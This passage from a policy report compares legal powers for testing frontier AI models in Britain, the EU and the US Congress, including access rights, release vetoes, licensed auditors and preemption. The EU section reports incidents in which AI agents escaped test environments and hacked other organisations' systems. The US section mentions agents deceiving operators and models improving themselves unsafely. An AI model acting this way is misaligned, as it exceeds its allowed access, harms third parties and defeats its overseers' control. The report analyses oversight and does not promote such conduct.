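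The other results are fairly reassuring for Britain. It never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although developers there could use the model immediately. Meta's releases were late or missing most often, about 26% of the time in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached either market late. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier.

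The study does support a milder version of the objection. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on what the law required. That suggests a vague testing duty would be riskier than a clear one with a deadline. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, said policymakers should consider delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

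Dean Ball, an American policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), argues that each week of delay to a release hurts developers financially, because they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months of broad availability, before competitors catch up. But testing need not delay a release if it runs alongside the company's own preparations. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit evaluator, received GPT-5 four weeks before its launch in 2025 and worked on it for about three. Those four weeks roughly match the 20 business days described as appropriate in the EU's code.

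Whether a law drives AI companies out of Britain probably depends more on what it adds to existing practice than on whether it is compulsory. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) warns that companies may leave over requirements they do not already meet, and recommends staying close to the EU's rules and to the safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024. A developer that already gives AISI a month with each model would have little reason to leave the British market over a law requiring the same.

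### Foreign companies and weak laws

A British right of access might have little practical effect. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British inspector has no power to enter an office in San Francisco. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. *From Turing to Tomorrow* adds that the Trump administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. According to RUSI, only the US government would get a voluntary preview under the president's June order on frontier AI.

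The usual reply is that a government can make access a condition of doing business. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that Britain is a market of nearly 70 million people and could impose the condition alone or with its partners. Ritchie also sees a law as a bargaining tool, because a country with rules can offer to adjust them in a negotiation.

This should work for ordinary commercial models, which developers want to sell everywhere, but not for models that are kept off the British market. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it. The most dangerous models may well be the ones that developers release this narrowly. To cover those models, Britain would need a law that reaches companies with any substantial British business, or an agreement with the American government. Researchers at the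 University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Britain would still have a use for a statute to deal with the companies, since a treaty would deal with the American government.

Some people who want strong regulation have reason to fear a narrow bill, because it could delay a better one for years. Parliamentary time is scarce, and once ministers have passed something called an AI act, they can say they have dealt with the problem. The Tony Blair Institute recognised this risk in 2024 and wanted the government to publish a timetable for later legislation alongside any narrow bill. It also suggested calling the bill something like the "AISI bill" so that nobody would mistake it for a full set of rules.

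However, waiting for a stronger statute can leave a country with none. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but in November 2026 a Commons committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The voluntary system also lets ministers say that they are dealing with the matter. A modest statute would at least produce evidence and expertise for a stronger one. The fear that it would prevent further regulation is more justified where the bill itself forbids other rules, as a US federal law can by preempting state laws.

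### Access without a veto

The main proposals combine access and control in different ways.

| Proposal | What developers would have to provide | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | Binding risk-management and reporting duties, with details of model access left to expert bodies | None for AISI, though a separate regulator may eventually be needed |
| Microsoft | The most advanced models, for government testing before release | Calls for a debate on banning the most dangerous capabilities |
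| Ritchie | Models for mandatory testing before release | A regulator separate from AISI would enforce safety requirements |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Models, training data and documents | AISI and other regulators could block a release |
| ControlAI | Detailed risk plans, to obtain a licence to train a model | AISI would become a regulator, with a board able to order shutdowns |

To support a right of access, one need only accept that the government has a legitimate interest in knowing what a frontier model can do and that developers will not always volunteer this information. If officials use the power badly, they waste some of a company's time and create a security risk that careful handling can reduce. Even if nobody can block the model, hospitals, banks and the National Cyber Security Centre can use the officials' findings to prepare for what it can do.

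A power to stop a release needs much more. Someone has to define how much risk is acceptable, and the Commons committee lists the lack of a definition as a separate gap from the lack of access and of a power to halt releases. The tests also have to be good enough to justify the decision. Current methods cannot show that a model is safe, so a licensing system that requires proof of safety in advance would be especially hard to run. A mistake in either direction is harmful, as the American order against Fable 5 showed in June.

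The Ada Lovelace Institute is right that a veto would give developers a stronger reason to take the tests seriously. But someone who thinks the science is too weak for a veto can still want compulsory access, partly because evaluators will improve their methods faster if they can count on seeing the models.

AISI would have needed different legal powers in the two disputed launches of 2026. It had already tested Fable 5, so a right of access would have changed nothing. A right to publish might have settled the question of what AISI found, but only a power over releases could have delayed the launch. AISI never reached a finding on Mythos 5.1, and a veto would have been little use without a right of access to the model.

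## What legal powers do Britain and the European Union have or plan?

British ministers have promised binding rules for frontier developers since 2024, but in December 2026 AISI still had no legal right to access a model. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

### Britain's promised AI bill

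Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation only for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. According to Rough, the new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for a session of Parliament. The speech was more cautious than the manifesto. Ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but listed no AI bill for the session.

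In January 2025, in a reply to a Commons committee, the British government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers and supporting international work on AI safety. A statute with that aim would not necessarily have required developers to disclose anything to AISI.

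The Guardian reported in June 2025 that the bill ministers first planned would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing. Ministers had delayed it because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was instead planning a broader bill for the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety.

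In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), the minister who replied for the technology department in *AI Security Institute*, did not say yes or no, but wrote that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" and that well-designed regulation could speed up adoption. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's chatbot, but it is much less useful to AISI, which tries to examine the underlying model before anyone has put it to use.

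Kyle's broader bill had still not appeared in January 2026, near the end of the session, when a member of Parliament complained that the promised regulation was "yet to be seen" and that companies did not know what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The session ended without it, and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed.

In June, Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, attributed "regulatory squeamishness" about AI partly to the fact that private companies are developing it, whereas governments developed early nuclear technology in their own laboratories. According to Parallel Parliament, she also said that the United States fears falling behind China, while Britain fears holding back growth and points to Europe as a warning. She still thought regulation was only a matter of time.

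Parliament gave ministers one relevant power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used this power by October, according to Rough.

Pressure grew in September, after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Later that month, in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, the AI minister denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

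### The clause in the cyber bill

By then, new powers over AI were most likely to come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In May 2026, after the launch of Mythos Preview, an MP asked whether the government would change the bill to deal with the new risks. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the bill already covered data centres and that the government would keep the matter under review.

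In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported in early September that several peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of proposed amendments, includes one from Baroness Kidron to test whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers chatbots and large language models.

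Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in wide use, during an emergency. A minister would first have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security failure in important networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators and AI providers would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. Those who failed to do so would have faced up to two years in prison. The amendment covered systems already in use and gave nobody a right to test a model before release.

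Ministers rejected amendments of this kind, but they were already considering powers of their own. Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could protect against AI cyberattacks and loss of control. He wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" and gave three examples of possible measures: reporting of near misses, action on risks that spread across organisations, and proper investigation of AI incidents.

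The government tabled its clause a week later, only weeks after rejecting the peers' versions. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith, who objected to how little time Parliament had to examine the clause, reads it much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models. Smith says politicians could then sanction companies that did not comply.

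The two descriptions are compatible, because a power to investigate incidents is of little use without a power to inspect. The clause's practical reach will depend heavily on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers plan to make after consulting industry.

The bill as introduced in November 2025 lets a regulator designate a developer as a "critical supplier" if it supplies an essential service directly and a failure in its systems could disrupt the service and significantly damage the economy or society. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, the bill could cover both the model and its developer. The heaviest ordinary fines in that version were £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

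This would be a real power over some developers, but an awkward substitute for a right of access. It would apply only if a British essential service used the developer's products, so, like a condition on British sales, it might not have covered Mythos 5.1. The bill also divides enforcement among sector regulators, which do not include AISI. An energy or water regulator would need AISI's help to test a frontier model competently.

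On 30 November, the prime minister's office said that the government "will pass" the bill, which was not yet law. The office's summary of the bill covered essential services, data centres and attack reporting, but did not mention AI testing.

### Ministers and the Commons committee

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, Parliament's most detailed case so far for legislation. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. A right of access would solve only the first of these problems, even if it worked perfectly.

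The committee treats independent verification of developers' safety claims as a separate problem. Even a tester who examines a model thoroughly may have no way to check the company's claims about how it trained the model, who can use it internally or how well it is protected from theft. The committee also found controls on training and internal use insufficient, which matters because a developer's staff may work with a powerful model for months before outsiders see it.

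The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI, which would let AISI keep working with developers as an evaluator. It says Britain may also need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, a framework of digital rights and an international convention. It believes a government accountable to Parliament must decide what level of risk is acceptable.

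Eleven days later, AISI's two directors warned Burnham about the growing risks in a letter dated 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He asked AISI to publish it the next day. AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

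Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy and money. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that he wants the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. For now, he has *asked* developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

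On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that independent testing before release should not become compulsory and that no single country could pass such a law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He mainly feared a situation in which Britain legislated and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

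Reynolds's first claim is too strong, because the EU has a law that lets officials test models, although the EU is a bloc of 27 countries with a much larger market than Britain's. His fear about access is harder to dismiss, but AISI lost access in September under the voluntary system, when there was no British law to provoke the companies or Washington. His position is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, if Smith reads it correctly. The government may see a difference between testing models that essential services already use and testing every frontier model before its release, but ministers have not yet explained how they distinguish the two.

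### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

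The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, working through its AI Office. The table summarises its main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request the documents the Act requires, and anything else it needs to check compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model through an interface or other technical means, and ask for source code | The AI Office must first consult the board of member states |
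| Measures (Article 93) | Ask a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk needs serious, substantiated concern arising from an evaluation |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The powers are designed for use in sequence. The office can start with an informal "structured dialogue", then request information. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only if that information is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If the evaluation confirms a serious risk, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

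Refusing to give access is itself grounds for a fine, as is giving a misleading answer to a formal request. The largest developers could in theory face fines of billions of euros. They can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Act does not, however, require the Commission to test a model before its launch. Under the code of practice, developers send the office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by about the time they release it, so the office may begin its own examination only after the model is on sale. AISI has no powers, yet it has often had access to models weeks earlier. If a frontier model is easy to copy or hard to recall, a Commission order to withdraw it may come too late to prevent harm.

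### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The first serious test of these powers concerns incidents, disclosed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

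Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. The EU adopted the exclusion to avoid burdening laboratories whose work never reaches the public. If the exclusion covers the incidents, then regardless of the damage the agents did, the Commission has no case under the Act.

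The Commission could draw several answers from the Act's text. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. That argument has a weakness, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. A better argument may be that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. And if a company had already released the model when it ran the test, it would struggle to describe the work as research before market entry.

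Much therefore depends on which model was involved in each incident and when its developer released it. If the lawyers are right, the EU has too little control over what developers do with a model before they release it, the same gap that the British committee found in Britain.

### The AI Office's staff and the code of practice

To use its powers well, the AI Office needs people who can test frontier models. In May 2024, the Commission announced plans for the office to have more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

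The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the scientific panel has places for 60 members. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluations, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Outside help is a sensible way to start quickly, but the office still needs enough expertise of its own to judge whether a contractor's test was sound, especially if a developer disputes the result in court.

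The office also depends on the code of practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting from autumn 2024 and published the final text in July 2025. Companies may choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way.

Two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that developers had privileged access to the drafting. The Commission invited developers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to make their points in large meetings and written comments. The two groups said participants at some of these meetings could do little more than vote for questions on an online platform.

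The Commission had announced the workshops at the outset and defended them by saying that the code was addressed mainly to developers. It promised to share minutes with all participants. When it published the final version, it stressed that independent experts had written the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including academics, civil society groups and copyright holders.

The Commission has a fair reason to consult developers separately, since only they know some of the practical details of training and testing a frontier model. Outsiders can read the minutes to follow what happened, but they do not get an equal chance to answer the companies' arguments while the chairs are redrafting. Even a thousand participants with a few minutes each may have less influence than a handful with repeated access.

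Some provisions did become softer between drafts. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must always assess to a list of risks for them to consider. The final code requires independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that dislikes scrutiny could abuse it unless the AI Office checks how hard the developer searched.

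This does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the drafters may have thought the earlier versions unworkable. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

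## What would the bills in the US Congress create?

Three texts in Congress would establish CAISI in law. None would give it the right to demand access to a model, which the European Commission has. A fourth proposal, from Senate Democrats, would make testing compulsory, but it is a set of principles with no legislative text. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

The oldest of the four proposals is the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced in February. In June the House Science Committee approved the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants a lasting legal basis for CAISI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew up the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.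 It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment, and is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on frontier AI. Cantwell published the fourth proposal in October, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | Senate Commerce Democrats' framework |
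|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Develop voluntary practices and testing standards, and assess AI systems | Test frontier models for threats to national and economic security, and publish standards | Test models, license private auditors and review their reports | NIST sets binding safety standards; government and outside experts test models continuously |
| Who appoints the director | No separate director; the head of NIST sets up the centre | Commerce Secretary, through an under secretary | Commerce Secretary | Not settled |
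| Government testing | Voluntary | Voluntary, by agreement | Voluntary, though large developers must undergo private audits | Compulsory |
| Right to demand access | None | None | None to models; audit reports and supporting material on request | Not settled |
| Right to publish | Guidelines, and combined data that identify no company | Its evaluations, but developers' information only with their consent | Summaries of audit findings, but developers' information only with their consent | Not settled, though developers must disclose risks |
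| After a bad result | Offer technical help | Publish it or inform the White House | Refer breaches to the Attorney General, who can seek fines or a court order | No release without a successful independent audit; penalties undecided |
| Authorised money | No sum in the section on the centre | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | None yet |
| Duration | No end date | Five years | Three years | Not settled |

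CAISI would still need Congress to appropriate the sums in the table. Under the Great American AI Act, it could also charge auditors and large developers fees to cover its costs and spend the fees without an appropriation.

### Permanent, but without power over developers

Only the Young and Cantwell bill would establish CAISI in law with no end date. NIST would have 90 days to set up the centre, whose mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The bill also rules out giving the director of NIST "any enforcement authority that was not in effect" the day before it became law.

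CAISI could assess AI systems under this bill, but only with public information or information that companies chose to provide. Each company would decide which of its material was confidential, and CAISI could share that material with other agencies only after combining it with other data and removing anything that identified the source. Most of the 17 functions in the bill involve writing guidelines, building tools and holding meetings. They include working on watermarking and listing occupations in which the country should train more people.

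The office of Sen. Young (2026) said the bill reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI. Under the bill, a future Commerce Secretary could not, acting alone, abolish the centre or replace its mandate as Lutnick did in 2025. But Congress would make permanent a mandate focused more on setting standards than on finding dangerous capabilities before release.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is closer to CAISI's present work, which it would put into law. The centre's director would make voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The bill does not give the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and the section creating the centre would expire after five years.

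Both House texts would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any discussion between agencies on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. With a guaranteed place in those discussions, CAISI could at least have given officials its view of Fable 5's safeguards before the export-control order in June. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also give CAISI a legal basis for sharing information and exchanging staff with institutes such as AISI in friendly countries.

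The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the director publish any evaluation, but not information that a developer provided unless the developer consents. It is unclear whether a test score counts as such information. CAISI could argue that it produced the score itself, and the developer could argue that the score reveals something about a model or safeguard it had supplied in confidence. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, that ambiguity could be enough to keep the findings secret.

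Both House texts also forbid federal, state and local governments to regulate the activity in question using what a developer tells CAISI. This is a sensible way to encourage companies to talk freely, but it is harder to reconcile with Obernolte's description of CAISI's evaluations as part of a toolbox for industry regulators, because the ban could stop those regulators from acting on what they learn. In his own draft, the ban might also conflict with the auditing system, under which CAISI is supposed to refer breaches for enforcement. Audit reports probably fall outside the ban, because developers and auditors submit them under a different section, but it would help if the drafters made this explicit.

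Obernolte wants a long-term mission for CAISI, but his draft would keep it in law for only three years. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, CAISI's legal basis would expire in January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. CAISI could probably continue by executive decision, as it does today. An expiry date makes Congress revisit a law on a fast-moving technology, and may win over members who would not vote for a permanent one. It also lets opponents end the system by not renewing the law.

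### How the licensed auditors would work

The Great American AI Act would put obligations on developers, but private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations, would do most of the checking. They would examine "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have begun or finished training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

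That computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. A company that developed one of the most advanced models with less computing power than that would not be audited, although CAISI's director would have to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2028.

Auditors would judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to cause the harm in one of several ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

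This provides a definition of acceptable risk, which the Commons committee found missing in Britain. But it would be very hard to apply, because an auditor would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits that are nearly as uncertain. A very useful model could also pass despite a risk that would rule out a less useful one.

The system has five steps:

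1. CAISI licenses the auditors. Each applicant submits a plan that describes its tests and how it would check that developers fix their faults. The director of CAISI must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The director must revoke a licence if, for instance, the auditor's methods become obsolete or models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous.
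2. The developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment.
3. The auditor examines the developer twice a year. It can see "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else it reasonably needs, subject to narrow limits that protect trade secrets. It checks whether the developer obeys the law and its own published safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough. CAISI can order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.
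4. The auditor reports to CAISI, listing any failures and the repairs it recommends. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer tells CAISI how it will respond and attaches the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. An auditor that later learns that an important finding no longer holds must tell CAISI within seven days.
5. The US Attorney General enforces the rules in court. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation if it fails to hire an auditor, denies the auditor access, does not file its response, fails to keep records or misleads CAISI in its response. State attorneys general who opt in can also sue.

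A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. But the list of violations does not include refusing to make a repair that the auditor recommends, or refusing CAISI's request for the material behind a report. The director has to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the first gap, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance. A developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined under another section, but one that follows a weak framework and ignores an auditor's advice to strengthen it might not be.

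No one would have a clear power to hold back a model, either. The audits would take place every six months, so a developer could release a new model months before the next audit. By the time of release, the developer would have to publish its own assessment of the model's catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders had taken part. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have launched Fable 5 in June, whatever AISI had found.

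The auditors' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and CAISI would publish only periodic summaries that combine their findings. The draft also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had checked. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor committed wilful misconduct. Audit firms might refuse the work without some protection of this kind, because no auditor could pay for a catastrophe. But this protection would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless audit.

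Developers would have a year to hire their first auditors, and the section would expire two years after that unless Congress renewed it.

In July, Trahan's office described a similar system, with the same maximum penalty, in its *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This bill would give the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. It covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the preceding three years, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. The bill also lets each developer choose its own licensed auditor, which critics of private auditing are likely to see as its weak point.

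### Cantwell's audit before release

Under Cantwell's October framework, NIST would write standards covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI agents that escape from test environments. Models covered by the standards "should not be released until they have undergone an independent audit" confirming that they comply.

A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that, under Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework, tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need the government's national security experts, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Developers would have to report safety incidents, including cases in which a model unsafely improves itself without human instruction. The aide said that Cantwell would decide on enforcement while turning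 the framework into a bill, and that enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties.

Eight months earlier, Cantwell had backed a bill based on voluntary practices. The new framework is much stronger than any of the three texts, but the hardest work remains. Someone still has to write standards precise enough for an auditor to decide whether they have been met, even though current tests cannot show that a model is safe.

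### Three years without state rules on development

In return for the new federal duties, the Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could keep laws of general application, ordinary rights to sue, and rules on what happens once a model is available for use.

The states acted on frontier AI before Congress did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with laws in California, New York and Illinois, and finds that it borrows many of their safety provisions but changes others, including the penalties and the definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois law, enacted in July, will require developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Congress passed the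 draft in early 2027, federal audits would start at about the same time and happen twice as often.

Supporters of preemption think a single national rule is valuable in itself. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Londono was responding to Cantwell, whose six principles do not address state law. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork".

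Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would accept preemption only if the federal system met minimum conditions, and then only for the specific job Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It also argues that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The draft meets some of these demands. It still allows ordinary lawsuits against developers, lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, and ends the preemption on the day the main federal duties expire. But the exchange is uneven, because the draft preempts state rules on the development of *any* model and regulates only the largest ones. For instance, a state could not set safety rules for training a small model specialised in designing viruses, even though the draft's federal duties would not cover that model.

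The ban on state rules would apply immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. During that year, states might be unable to enforce similar duties already in their laws.

It is also unclear where development ends. A state law that requires a developer to publish its safety framework governs both how the company trains a model and how it releases one. A state might avoid the ban by making a test a condition of release instead of training, but developers would probably challenge that in court. Congress could prevent this dispute by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which has no preemption clause, but developers would then have no new duties.

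### Where the proposals stand

The AI Security and Innovation Act won committee approval in June, but to become law it must also pass the full House and the Senate and go to the president. The Young and Cantwell bill is before the Senate as S. 3952. The Great American AI Act was a draft without a bill number. Cantwell's framework may become more than one bill, according to the committee aide.

In September the most promising negotiation was over another bill, which Cruz was working on with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of some models, with the federal courts involved. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to ask developers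 for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

These powers would go well beyond those in the three CAISI texts, and CAISI's test results would be an obvious source of evidence for a court. The powers were again offered in exchange for preemption, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

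The talks slowed within weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week, but a day later wrote that they disagreed about how far it should go. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

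*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to Cruz and Klobuchar. Cruz said that he was "frustrated" and that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill. Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of a new Congress in January. In early October John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was also working on an AI bill, in talks that did not include Cantwell. By mid-October Anthropic was circulating its own draft.

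Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Roll Call pointed out that Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats controlled the Senate, which would give her framework a much better chance of becoming a bill.

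## How could the industry capture an evaluation body?

The bills in Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, but it would still need developers' consent to test their models. Companies also hold much of the information an evaluator needs and employ many of the people it wants to hire, which gives them other ways to influence its reports. Economists have studied such influence for more than fifty years, mostly in agencies that set prices or issue licences. Their theories need some changes to apply to a body that only tests and reports.

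### What counts as capture

People often call an agency captured simply because it made decisions that companies liked. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that such claims usually rest on little evidence. They compare this evidence to a bitter argument between a son and his father a few days before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him.

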